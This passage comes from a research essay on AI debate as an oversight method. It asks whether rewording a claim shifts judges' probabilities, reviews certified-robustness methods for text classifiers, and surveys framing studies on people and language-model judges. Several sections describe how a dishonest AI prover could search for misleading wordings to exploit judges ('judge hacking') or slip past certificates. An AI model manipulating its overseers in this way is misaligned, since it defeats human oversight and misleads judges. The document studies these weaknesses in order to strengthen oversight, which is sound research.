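A more practical approach is to limit what debaters can write. They could start by replacing hedging words with numbers. In "the drug probably reduced pain", each reader has to decide what "probably" means. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator already states its confidence as a number, separately from the subclaim. In the last round of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, changing that number from 0.80 to 0.82 changes the reward by exactly 0.02, as long as the prover's call of "too low" or "too high" stays the same. This follows from the protocol's rules, without assuming anything about how people read.

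The shift is harder to bound when an edit changes a number in the claim. Suppose a judge thinks a drug's true effect is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 25 points. Changing "at least 10 points" to "at least 11 points" then shifts the judge's probability by 0.05, and within this range L is 0.05 per point. If the judge learns that the effect is 10.4 points, the same edit shifts the probability from 1 to 0.

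Fixed sentence templates would prevent many other changes. One template might be "[Study] was sound and found that [treatment] reduced [outcome] more than [comparison] did". Debaters would fill each slot from a list, so nobody could insert "no", and a program would treat a new entry in any slot as a new claim at a distance of 1. Guan and Hou's proposal to limit subclaims to a few types with required fields would work similarly.

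Templates also avoid translating free text into logic, which models often get wrong. In *LogicSkills* (2026), models translated about 70% of sentences correctly. Half of the 1,803 wrong translations were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, so a program that checks only the form would accept them. A debater using templates still has to choose one that expresses the intended claim.

The rules could then permit a short list of edits, such as swapping the drug and the placebo while changing "more" to "less". For each edit, the designer would prove that the original and edited sentences are true in the same cases under the template's official interpretation. Here that interpretation compares the average change in pain on the drug with the average change on the placebo. The distance between the two sentences is then zero, so the edit cannot shift the probability assigned by a coherent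 judge who follows that interpretation.

Whether real readers follow it is an empirical question. Suppose pain fell on the drug and rose on the placebo. Both sentences are officially true, but some readers may reject "a placebo reduced pain less than the drug did" because it suggests that the placebo reduced pain.

Restricting the language makes such effects easier to test. A template with five optional edits has at most 32 versions, so experimenters could try every version on a sample of studies, but they could not try every study that a debater might later put in the template. If a random sample of 300 subclaims contained no shift above the limit, up to about 1% of all subclaims could still have larger shifts, at 95% confidence. That result would support a claim about most subclaims, but a bounded-shift guarantee has to cover all of them.

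Templates also limit which arguments debaters can make. The drug trial template doesn't work for the question about a library's version at the end of the software debate. A designer would have to write a template for that question too, and then test how people read it.

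## Can a machine judge be built so that few edits mean a small shift?

A distance computed from the text alone gives no useful bound on how far human judges shift. But experimenters often replace the human judge with a language model trained on human judgments, as Guan and Hou did, and a developer can design a model so that its answers provably change little when few words change. Ordinary model judges lack this guarantee. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tested several and found none that stayed reliable under every kind of change to its input. In most of the tests, formatting changes affected them more than paraphrasing did.

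A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's answer stays the same under all changes up to some size. Most methods for producing one come from image recognition, where pixel changes too small to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. These methods don't carry over directly to text, because an edit can change a text's length and a word, unlike a pixel value, can't be increased by 0.1.

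### Averaging over shortened copies

The first certificates to cover insertions, deletions and replacements together came from work on malicious software. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) wanted a detector that an attacker couldn't fool by editing a few bytes of a program. Their method, randomized deletion, makes many copies of the input, drops each element of each copy with a fixed probability p, and averages the detector's answers across the copies. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to the words of a text.

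Let g(t) be the probability that a model answers yes to a randomly shortened copy of text t, and suppose t′ differs from t by r word edits. We can shorten both texts with the same coin flips. Each word they share gets one coin, and a replaced word shares a coin with its replacement. An inserted or deleted word, which appears in only one of the texts, gets its own. With probability p^r, the coins remove every edited word. The two copies are then identical, so the model treats them identically. Only the remaining cases can make the averages differ, and therefore

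|g(t) − g(t′)| ≤ 1 − p^r.

This holds for any model, however it reads. (The 2023 proof reaches the same bound by lining up the longest sequence of elements that the two inputs have in common.)

With p = 0.9, one edit shifts the average by at most 0.1 and three edits by at most 0.27. The bound for r edits is 1 − p^r, which is never more than r × (1 − p), so this is a bounded-shift guarantee with L = 0.1 per word for every pair of texts.

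The drawback is that each copy keeps only about one word in ten. A typical copy of the 16-word subclaim about study 4 contains one or two words, and 19% of the copies are empty. A four-level debate with a ρ of 3 allows a shift of only about 0.0012. To keep a one-word edit within that limit, the deletion rate p has to rise to about 0.9988, which would leave 98% of the copies of the subclaim empty.

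### From an average to an answer

The model can turn the average into a yes or no in two ways. It can answer from a single random copy, which makes J equal to g, so the bound applies directly, but an answer based on one or two words will often be wrong. It can also take a majority vote over many copies, but then J is always 0 or 1 and jumps when g crosses 1/2.

Published certificates use the majority vote and report a certified radius, the number of edits that provably can't change the answer. For example, if 90% of the copies get a yes, the answer is safe as long as the average can't fall by 0.4 or more. With p = 0.9, the radius is then four edits, and it rises to only six if every copy gets a yes.

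Nobody can compute g exactly for a long text, so the method estimates it. In the experiments on text, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose each answer and another 4,000 to certify it. The certificates hold with 95% confidence.

### What the certificates cover

Randomized deletion works well when the evidence is spread over a long input. On one set of Windows programs, Huang and colleagues deleted 99.5% of the bytes and still classified 96.5% of the programs correctly, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary detector. The median radius was 137 bytes, against a theoretical maximum of 138 at that deletion rate, but 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file. At 99.9% deletion, the median radius rose to 688 bytes, but accuracy fell to 83.7%.

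*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the deletion rate for texts depend on their length, because longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and remain classifiable. In one setting, film reviews of average length and much longer ones all shrink to about 23 words. The table shows the results when the deletion rate for a text of average length is 90%. The last column is the mean certified radius in words, with misclassified texts counted as zero.

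| Task | Average length in words | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with deletion | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating of a review, from 1 to 5 (Yelp) | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 |
| Positive or negative film review (IMDB) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 |
| Spam or not (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 |
| Unreliable news or not (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 |

A version that tuned the deletion rate for each range of lengths certified 12.35 edits on average for spam, with an accuracy of 96.9%.

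Spam usually contains many telltale signs, so a classifier can recognise it from a tenth of its words. A single phrase may separate a three-star review from a four-star one, and on star ratings the method loses 12 points of accuracy to cover less than one edit on average. Huang and colleagues suggest that performance suffered more on film reviews than on their other tasks partly because a single word such as "not" can matter. For film reviews, accuracy falls fairly steadily as the radius grows. When the 2025 experiments raised the minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95%, the mean radius rose from 0.34 to 4.26 words and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.3%. A leaf claim in a debate is harder than any of these cases, since it may be one sentence long and depend on one word.

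Running a model thousands of times per answer also takes a lot of compute. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) cuts the certification step to a single run by using a faster substitute test, calibrated on a sample of inputs. The guarantee then holds only on average, so up to a chosen share of future inputs may pass the test even though an edit has changed the answer. Those inputs must also come from the same source as the sample. A debate doesn't meet this condition, because the prover decides which subclaims to write. The certificates for language models in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) also allow a set share of a prompt's variants to fail, 10% in one test, and a prover could search for those variants.

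### Networks that change slowly by construction

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) shows how a single run of a neural network, without random copies, can establish that a few edits won't change its answer. Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance, counted here in characters. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. If one layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most 2, and the next by at most 3, the two together can enlarge it by a factor of at most 6. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate this factor for each layer of a small text classifier and divide the layer's output by it. One character edit can then change the winning answer's lead by at most 1, so if an answer leads by 2.5, two edits cannot overturn it.

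The constraint lowers accuracy much more than deletion does. On AG-News, where the task is to sort news items by topic, the best network classified 74.8% of items correctly. It was both correct and provably stable against one character edit on 38.8% of items, and against two edits on 13.9%. On SST-2, a set of short passages from film reviews, the constraint lowered accuracy from 86–89% to 63–67%. A classifier that ignored the text would score about 56%. The share of SST-2 passages certified against two edits never exceeded 2%.

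Part of the shortfall comes from the proof rather than the network, because multiplying the worst-case factors exaggerates how much the whole network's output can change. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried every one-character edit individually, up to 85,686 for a single news item, the network was correct and stable on 62% of items.

The method covers only simple convolutional networks, which process a text through a sliding window of a few characters. Today's language models are transformers, and a standard transformer has no fixed limit on how much it can enlarge a difference between inputs. Language models also read tokens, chunks of several characters, so one edit can change the tokens for a whole word. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review from July, presents the 2025 method as the way to train a text classifier with a bound of this kind.

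### Meaningful edits get the same protection

Huang and colleagues use the sentences "He likes cat", "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" to show a problem with certificates. The second and third each differ from the first by one word, so a certificate of radius 1 around the first guarantees the same answer for all three. If the question is whether he likes cats, at least one of those answers must be wrong.

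The same thing happens to a debate judge when someone inserts "no" into the subclaim about study 4. A model that answers from a single shortened copy with p = 0.9 can shift by at most 0.1 between the two versions, so it must be wrong at least 45% of the time on at least one of them. Even a one-level debate with a ρ of 3 needs a leaf error below about 0.033. To achieve that, the judge would have to shift by at least 0.93 when the "no" is added. It could then drop at most one word in 15, and the bound for a single edit would be at least 0.93.

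It doesn't help to leave the evidence whole, for instance by giving the model all of study 4 and deleting words only from the claim. The bound holds for any model, even one with complete information about the study, because the "no" is missing from 90% of the copies.

A majority vote can get both sentences right even when the averages differ only slightly, such as 0.53 for the true subclaim and 0.47 for the false one. But the certified radius is then zero for both sentences, because one edit changes the answer. So when a claim and its negation are one word apart, a judge can't both tell them apart and have a certificate that covers a one-word edit. In their 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning.

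### Limiting the certificate to synonyms

One way around this is to cover only edits that shouldn't matter. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe a method that Jia and colleagues introduced in 2019, which assumes that an attacker can replace words only with synonyms from a fixed list. The network represents each word as a vector. For each word in the text, the method finds the lowest and highest value of each vector entry across the word and its listed synonyms. It then calculates the range of scores the network could produce from any values within those limits. If the whole range favours one answer, no combination of synonyms can change that answer. If eight words in a subclaim have four synonyms each, one certificate covers all 390,625 versions.

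Under such a certificate, the model can still change its output when "hates" replaces "likes", because "hates" isn't on the list for "likes". Similarly, a judge could treat "relieved pain" like "reduced pain" and still change its answer when someone inserts "no". But the certificate doesn't cover insertions or changes of word order, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge's answer will stay stable under a harmless rewording such as "a placebo reduced pain less than the drug did".

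The value of the guarantee also depends on how well the listed replacements preserve meaning. The algorithm in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) sorts the replacements that attackers use, and its categories include antonyms and synonyms for a different sense of the word. "Noise" is a synonym of "sound", but not in "Study 4 was sound". Some pairs are harder to judge. "Trial" often works in place of "study", but if study 4 only observed patients who were already taking the drug, calling it a trial makes the subclaim false.

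*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) leaves these decisions to software. The program hides random words in a text, fills the gaps with synonyms and has ChatGPT-3.5 answer each version. The synonyms come mainly from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, and from words with similar embeddings. The program discards any version whose embedding is too far from the original's and keeps the largest cluster of the rest. This kind of similarity check passed every altered instruction in Frias's test. In the paper's opening example, replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" changes a model's assessment of how an airline handled a delay. Wang and colleagues treat this as the model's mistake, but a polite response to a delay may not be a thoughtful one.

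They report an average certified radius of 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG-News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As stated, these certificates cover replacing a word with any other word, not only with a synonym. On a maths problem, a radius of 1 would therefore mean that changing "3 apples" to "5 apples" would not change the model's answer, even though it would usually change the right one.

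The proof also wrongly assumes that two texts produce the same copy whenever every word in which they differ is hidden. The program replaces each hidden word with a synonym, so if one text has "likes" where the other has "hates", their copies may have "enjoys" and "detests" and still differ. The reported radii are therefore better read as a measure of how consistently the model answered than as a guarantee.

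A debate designer could have people check the list instead, ideally separately for each sentence template, because two words may be interchangeable in one sentence but not in another. The certificate would then prove that the approved replacements don't change the model's output. The designer would still have to trust the reviewers' judgment that those replacements preserve the meaning.

### The model and the people it imitates

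In a debate judged by a certified model, a prover gains little by trying wordings that differ in a word or two. If the model answers from one shortened copy with p = 0.9, the prover can raise the chance of a yes by at most 0.1 by choosing among wordings one edit apart.

A certificate also applies to the model's mistakes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, stresses that a certificate establishes stability, not correctness, so a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays wrong about everything near it. Suppose a prover finds a false subclaim that the model accepts with a certified radius of six edits. If an opponent proposes a clearer wording within six edits, the model will give the same wrong answer.

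None of this carries over to human judges. The proof for randomized deletion works because the model usually never sees the edited word, whereas a person reads the whole sentence. Training the model to imitate people would give a useful bound on human shifts only if the imitation were close. If the model's probability were within a of the human J for every text, the human shift could exceed the model's by at most 2a. But if careful judges shift by 0.94 when "no" is inserted, as in the earlier example, and the model shifts by at most 0.1, then a is at least 0.42. A tighter bound on the model would raise this minimum for pairs like this one. For harmless edits a might be small, but the designer would have to know that it was small for every wording a prover could choose, and agreement on a sample of texts doesn't establish that.

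## How far do rewordings move the probabilities that people and models give?

Without a guarantee, researchers have to measure how far rewording shifts judges' probabilities. Most of the measurements come from psychology experiments with everyday questions and from benchmarks for language models. For comparison, the stability condition with a ρ of 3 allows a leaf error of about 0.033 in a one-level debate, 0.011 with two levels and 0.0012 with four.

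### Asking the same question twice

A judge may answer the same question differently when asked twice, so part of a measured shift may not come from the wording. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models ten times about each of 50 medical dilemmas with two defensible options. In 82% of the dilemmas, a typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts from each of 6,075 inputs, and differences between inputs accounted for about 96% of the variance. The remaining 4% means that two forecasts from the same input typically differed by 0.28 of the overall standard deviation. In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025), the forecasting system's probabilities stayed within 1% across runs.

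Older, smaller models could be much less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini repeatedly compared the same pairs of answers, and its flip rate ranged from 0% to 46% across ten questions.

People's answers also vary when the wording stays the same. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reanalyses an experiment in which participants judged every probability twice, and attributes several well-known biases to random error. Such variation can't explain a difference between two large groups who read different wordings, because it affects both groups equally. Most of the experiments on people below compare groups in this way. They did not ask anyone the same question twice, so they don't show how much one person's answers would have varied without a change in wording.

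### Spelling out the parts of an event

Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) presented in *Support Theory*, gives a formula for how the description of an event affects its judged probability. The probability of a description H against an alternative A is

s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)],

where s is the strength of the evidence that each description brings to mind. Suppose a judge is considering whether study 4 has a serious flaw, and the evidence for a flaw has a strength of 2 against 8 for no flaw. The probability is 0.20. Now someone rewords the claim as "a serious flaw in its randomization, its record-keeping, its statistics or anything else". The meaning is the same, but the list may remind the judge of a worry about the records. If that raises the strength from 2 to 3, the probability rises to 3/11, or 0.27.

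Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that spelling out, or unpacking, an event raises its judged probability, and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. The probabilities people gave to two complementary possibilities added up to 1, but when there were more than two possibilities, the total exceeded 1.

*Medicine in words and numbers* found the same pattern in three medical cases. About 85 participants gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for everything else, shown either as a single item or as a list. Replacing the single item with a list raised the totals in all three cases, whether participants answered in words, numbers or both. After accounting for the response scale, the length of the list explained 26% to 38% of the remaining variation between participants.

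Later experiments found that unpacking can also leave a probability unchanged or lower it. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues) found no change when the list contained typical examples and a lower probability when it contained atypical ones. For instance, people think death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that extra detail often made an event seem less likely, because people took the difficulty of the sentence as a sign that the event was improbable. *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz) describes conditions in which the probabilities people give to all the parts add up to less than 1. So extra detail does not reliably raise or lower the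 probability, and a prover could choose examples that move it in the direction that helps its case.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a different explanation for totals above 1. In the simpler model on which it builds, a person imagines N cases, counts how many fit and then pulls the result towards one half. A constant α sets the strength of the pull, and M possibilities that cover every case have probabilities that add up to

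1 + (M − 2) × α / (N + 2α).

With N = 8 and α = 1, the probabilities of two possibilities add up to 1, and those of five add up to 1.3. Under this account, the excess comes from asking about more parts, not from any particular word.

### Two names for the same event

"Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" and "the hottest day of next week will be Sunday" describe the same event, but the first wording suggests two outcomes and the second suggests seven. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich reported that people who know little about a question lean towards equal probabilities for the outcomes the wording suggests. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of their studies with 603 Americans recruited online. Each participant saw only one style of wording. The table shows the average probabilities.

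| Event | Two outcomes suggested | More outcomes suggested | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 31.9% | 26.7% | 5.3 |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse scoring title | 27.7% | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| IBM's shares rise most of 30 companies' | 19.8% | 18.0% | 1.8 |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% | 10.1 |
| An applicant gets a job offer | 59.9% | 47.5% | 12.4 |

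Ding and Feldman count this as a mostly successful replication. The effects were smaller than in 2003 relative to the spread of answers, although answers to the weekday question moved by 10 points, close to the original 11. They found no reliable effect for IBM's shares. The estimated shift there was 1.8 points, but the 95% interval extends to about 5, so the result doesn't establish that the shift is small enough for a debate.

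Even the smallest average shift in the table, 0.018, is larger than the leaf allowance in a two-level debate, and the three largest exceed the one-level allowance. However, these are shifts in degrees of belief about uncertain events, whereas J measures how many judges answer yes. A judge who can consult study 4 should rely less on an equal split. But having some relevant information does not always remove the effect. Answers to the job question shifted most, even though it was the one question for which participants had such information, an excerpt from a recommendation letter.

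### Gains, losses and words for probability

In the most famous framing experiment, published in 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The safe programme was chosen by 72% when it was described as saving 200 people, but by 22% when the same outcome was described as 400 deaths. The Many Labs project replicated the effect in 2014 with more than 6,000 participants, at roughly half its original size. *Privacy-preserving Meta-analysis through Low-Rank Basis Hunting* (2026) describes the outcome measured as a choice between two options. The experiment therefore measures what people prefer under each wording, and their preferences can change without any change in what they believe.

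The edit may also change the meaning, since a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues more generally that different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if the paraphrases can legitimately be read differently.

Words such as "likely" leave even more room for interpretation. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), only five expressions, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", have been matched to similar enough numbers across studies to form standard scales. Negative wording makes the numbers people assign less precise, even if the average stays the same. The paper also reviews earlier work in which a model gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement the model believed. "Study 4 was probably sound" may therefore convey a different probability to a judge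 who already trusts the study.

The way an experimenter asks for a number also matters. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that five models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 points. Rephrasing the request as a question about percentages changed the result by less than 0.10 for four of the five. That is small compared with the overconfidence, but a change below 0.10 could still be three times the allowance for a one-level debate.

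### Rewriting scientific claims for models

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models whether a table or figure supported a claim from a scientific paper. Each claim came with two versions of the evidence, the original and one altered so that the claim was false. Another model rewrote the claims in seven ways. The probability of "supported" is the share of ten runs in which a model gave that answer. The table shows the lowest and highest average change among the eleven models.

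| Rewrite | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar | −0.011 to +0.014 | −0.013 to +0.026 |
| Improve the flow | −0.024 to +0.007 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Match academic style | −0.027 to +0.008 | −0.006 to +0.025 |
| Appeal to reviewers | −0.065 to −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.010 |
| Sound more cautious | +0.018 to +0.062 | +0.024 to +0.090 |
| Add one decorative word | −0.017 to +0.007 | −0.014 to +0.011 |
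| Add one hedging word | +0.004 to +0.025 | +0.014 to +0.037 |

Ordinary polishing had little effect by the standards of most applications. Its largest average shifts were within the allowance for a one-level debate but exceeded the allowance for a two-level one. Cautious rewrites moved every model towards "supported", and eight of the eleven models moved further for false claims than for true ones.

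A good judge should respond to some of these rewrites, because they change the meaning. A cautious rewrite might turn "46.6% of participants" into "approximately 46.6%", which is easier to satisfy. Wu and colleagues removed rewrites that put hedges before numbers or comparisons, and the shifts remained. Four researchers also checked 282 of the rewrites and judged 82% of them consistent with the original, although they often disagreed about which ones were not. The table therefore includes some edits that slightly change the meaning, and even experts can't reliably separate them from the rest.

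Most verdicts stayed the same, and flip rates were mostly below 15%, because the models' probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1 and a change of a few points didn't move them across one half. Wu and colleagues expect larger effects on harder questions, where the probabilities start near one half.

### Unchanged accuracy can hide changed verdicts

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested whether judges could find the step where an AI system went wrong. Paraphrasing the reasoning at that step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.35, and both 95% intervals included zero. The 285 cases were enough to rule out a large drop in accuracy, but not changes of two or three points in either direction.

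Accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change, because a rewording can correct some answers and spoil others. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports on 32 model judges deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, changing how the questions were presented changed 1,524 answers, including 701 that went from right to wrong and about 699 that went from wrong to right. On a second dataset, it spoiled 549 answers and corrected about 525. Average accuracy hardly changed on either dataset, but a dishonest prover needs only the rewordings that make a right answer wrong.

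Average shifts can be misleading in the same way. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, asked three small models about pairs of claims where exactly one was true, such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue". The two probabilities should add up to 1. When Qwen3-4B was given the evidence, its totals were off by 0.17 on average. But 215 of its 288 totals were exactly 1, so the other 73 must have been off by about 0.67 on average.

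In *FramingQA* (2026), nine models answered questions that suggested either the correct answer or a wrong one. Average accuracy was strong, but there was almost no robustness across combinations of framings. Suggesting a wrong answer changes more than the wording, because it adds a false presupposition, but debaters would have strong reason to write that way.

Some tests of consistency also tolerate shifts that would be too large for a debate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat a model's forecasts as prices and calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning by exploiting inconsistencies. If a model gives two paraphrases the probabilities p and q, the sure profit is

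−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

A pair fails the check when the profit is at least 0.01. Answers of 0.50 and 0.40 only just fail. Answers of 0.90 and 0.86 pass easily, with a profit of 0.004, even though the shift of 0.04 between them is more than 30 times the allowance for a four-level debate.

### Does changing more words cause a larger shift?

Chandak and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the medical background of each dilemma fixed and paraphrased only the phrases that expressed a value, such as what the patient wanted. They aimed to change between 20% and 100% of the words in each phrase. Each model answered every version ten times, and the flip rate was the share of answers that differed from that model's usual answer to the original.

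The amount of rewording had almost no relation to the flip rate. The rank correlation was 0.046, so the number of changed words explained about 0.2% of the variation in ranks. But the flip rate rose sharply when Chandak and colleagues reversed the meaning of a phrase, for example so that the patient preferred the other treatment.

At every level of paraphrasing, the average flip rate stayed below 9%, compared with 3% when the model read the identical text again. Chandak and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two, but their test compares ranks, so it is not very sensitive to a few large changes. An increase of up to six points could mean slightly more flips in every dilemma or a complete reversal in one dilemma out of 17. A six-point increase would also be about 50 times the four-level allowance.

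The kind of edit predicts how far a judgment will move better than the size of the edit does. Wu and colleagues found that one hedging word generally had more effect on false claims than rewriting the whole sentence for fluency. In Imel and Qi's tests, replacing a claim with its complement produced a discrepancy two to ten times as large as the shift from a paraphrase. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) switched four safety judges from a strict standard to a lenient one, and between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts flipped. At least 99% of those flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the type of change accounted for 25% of the variance in judges' shifts. Differences in how models reacted to the same type of change accounted for another 6%, and differences in its effect from question to question accounted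 for 8%.

A distance based on the kind of edit would therefore predict shifts better than a word count, but these figures leave much of the variance unexplained. An embedding distance might also do better than a word count, although a statement's embedding is often closer to that of its negation than to that of a paraphrase.

### Order and surrounding text

Models can react to the order of information even when no word changes. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that ordinary paraphrases were mostly harmless, but that rearranging equivalent evidence was not. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the odds of a flipped verdict were 4.7 times as high after swapping the positions of two answers as after adding a neutral note, and 18.3 times as high after changing the emotional tone. For example, if the neutral note flipped 2%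 of verdicts, swapping positions would flip about 9% and changing the tone would flip about 27%.

Irrelevant details can also affect how consistent a model's probabilities are with each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for forecasts about share returns and measured the guaranteed profit from betting against them. Irrelevant context could increase this profit tenfold. In J(t, c), adding such details changes the context c.

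The evidence that question order affects people's answers is weaker. Ding and Feldman presented their questions in random order, and the order had no overall effect on the IBM question. But participants who answered it first gave 21.9% under one wording and 13.9% under the other, while those who answered it later showed no such gap. Only one of two statistical tests met the strict threshold that Ding and Feldman had set for this comparison, so the difference may be due to chance.

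### Are stronger models steadier?

Stronger models are often more consistent, but not in every respect. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly unanimous answers to 92% of Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas, compared with 80% for GPT-5.2. But its majority recommendation differed from the older model's on 6 of the 50, so switching models can change more verdicts than paraphrasing does. Wu and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how much it shifted. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the larger models reacted more strongly to cautious and persuasive wording, possibly because they detected it more readily.

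A model with steady answers may also be a poor stand-in for human judges. Chandak and colleagues gave the same 50 dilemmas to 25 physicians, and in 24 of them no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The models still gave almost unanimous answers to many of those 24, and the variability of their answers was practically unrelated to the physicians' disagreement. A small shift in a model's answers to such a question is therefore weak evidence of how far physicians' answers would shift.

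### Training, incentives and an opponent

Most of these experiments use short questions, and the human participants are usually untrained and see only one wording. A debate judge would have training and evidence, and an opponent could object that a subclaim is misleading and offer a clearer version. These differences are a serious objection to applying the figures above directly to debate. The few experiments relevant to this objection give mixed results.

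The way options are presented can influence even experts. Ding and Feldman describe a study in which how job applicants were grouped, for instance by nationality or university, influenced which ones people selected. Experienced human resources staff showed the same effect. The study measured selections, so it doesn't show how far an expert's probabilities would move.

There is little evidence on whether incentives change the effect of wording. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich offered 144 people a choice between $10 for sure and $50 if General Motors' shares rose most in the Dow Jones index, and some participants received real payouts. The share who took the gamble was 23% under one wording and 11% under the other. Ding and Feldman used IBM's shares and paid a flat fee. In their experiment, 21% and 24% took the gamble, which is not a reliable difference. Real money didn't remove the effect in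 the original study, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the influence of money.

Pointing out a bias can reduce it without eliminating it. The "unlikelihood effect" is the tendency to think an outcome less likely when its probability is split into several smaller ones. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports that a visual aid reduced the effect, but a strong effect remained in one experiment. Most participants who had seen the separate probabilities did not know the total. An opponent in a debate could state the total, which might work better than the visual aid.

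Models seem to give much more consistent probabilities when they see two wordings together. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related events, including the same event under different descriptions. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every pairing of model and rule. When they were asked in one conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. In a debate, an opponent who quotes the alternative wording might produce a similar improvement. But a model can make its second answer match the first even when the first is wrong, so the debater whose wording comes first might gain an advantage.

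Reminding models of the rules of probability and showing them opposing opinions are less reliable. Imel and Qi told their models that the probabilities of two complementary claims must add up to 1. This made Gemma more consistent, made no difference to Llama's consistency when the evidence was visible, and made Qwen less consistent by about 0.1 when the evidence was not visible. They also showed the models varying numbers of opposing opinions, and some inconsistency remained in all 54 combinations they tried. Those opinions were only probabilities, whereas an opponent in a debate gives reasons. Reasons are also risky, since *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites evidence that longer explanations from a model make people more confident in its answer whether or not the answer is right.

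No study of debate judges appears to have measured the probability of a subclaim before and after a rewording, with or without an opponent's objection. Guan and Hou's trial of prover-estimator debate did not include rewordings either.

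## What do the protocols' guarantees lose without a text distance?

The theorems about debate don't rely on a text distance, so they remain true without one. They define the correct answer by the oracle's answers to exact strings, and a reworded sentence is a different string. The weak point is inferring that a claim is true because judges say yes to the text that states it.

### When judges decide what counts as true

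Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their results about prover-estimator debate for questions with checkable proofs. They define the answer to a question as yes if at least one text passes a fixed check, which may include questions to the judge. The answer is no if at least one text passes a corresponding check for "no". The theorems cover only questions where exactly one of these kinds of text exists. This definition matches the ordinary meaning of truth if judges never make mistakes, but if wording can mislead them, a single misleading text makes a false claim count as true.

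If only four of the nine painkiller studies are favourable, the claim "most are favourable" is false, and a dishonest prover needs one more yes. If the judge misreads one wording in ten, independently of the others, and the prover can try ten wordings for each of the five unfavourable studies, it has 50 attempts and a 99.5% chance that at least one succeeds. With five favourable studies the claim is true, but a prover arguing for "no" has the same chance, because it only has to get one favourable study rejected. When some texts lead the judge to "yes" and others to "no", the question has no correct answer in the formal sense, and the theorems don't apply to it.

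*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls it "judge hacking" when AI systems exploit the beliefs, intuitions and biases of human judges. A judge's average error rate may understate this danger. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

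### The reward for honesty

In prover-estimator debate, completeness depends on stability but soundness doesn't. The soundness proof constructs an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the right answers. A lying prover then gains almost nothing by disputing them, and it rarely collects the opening reward, because the estimator gives its false claim a low probability.

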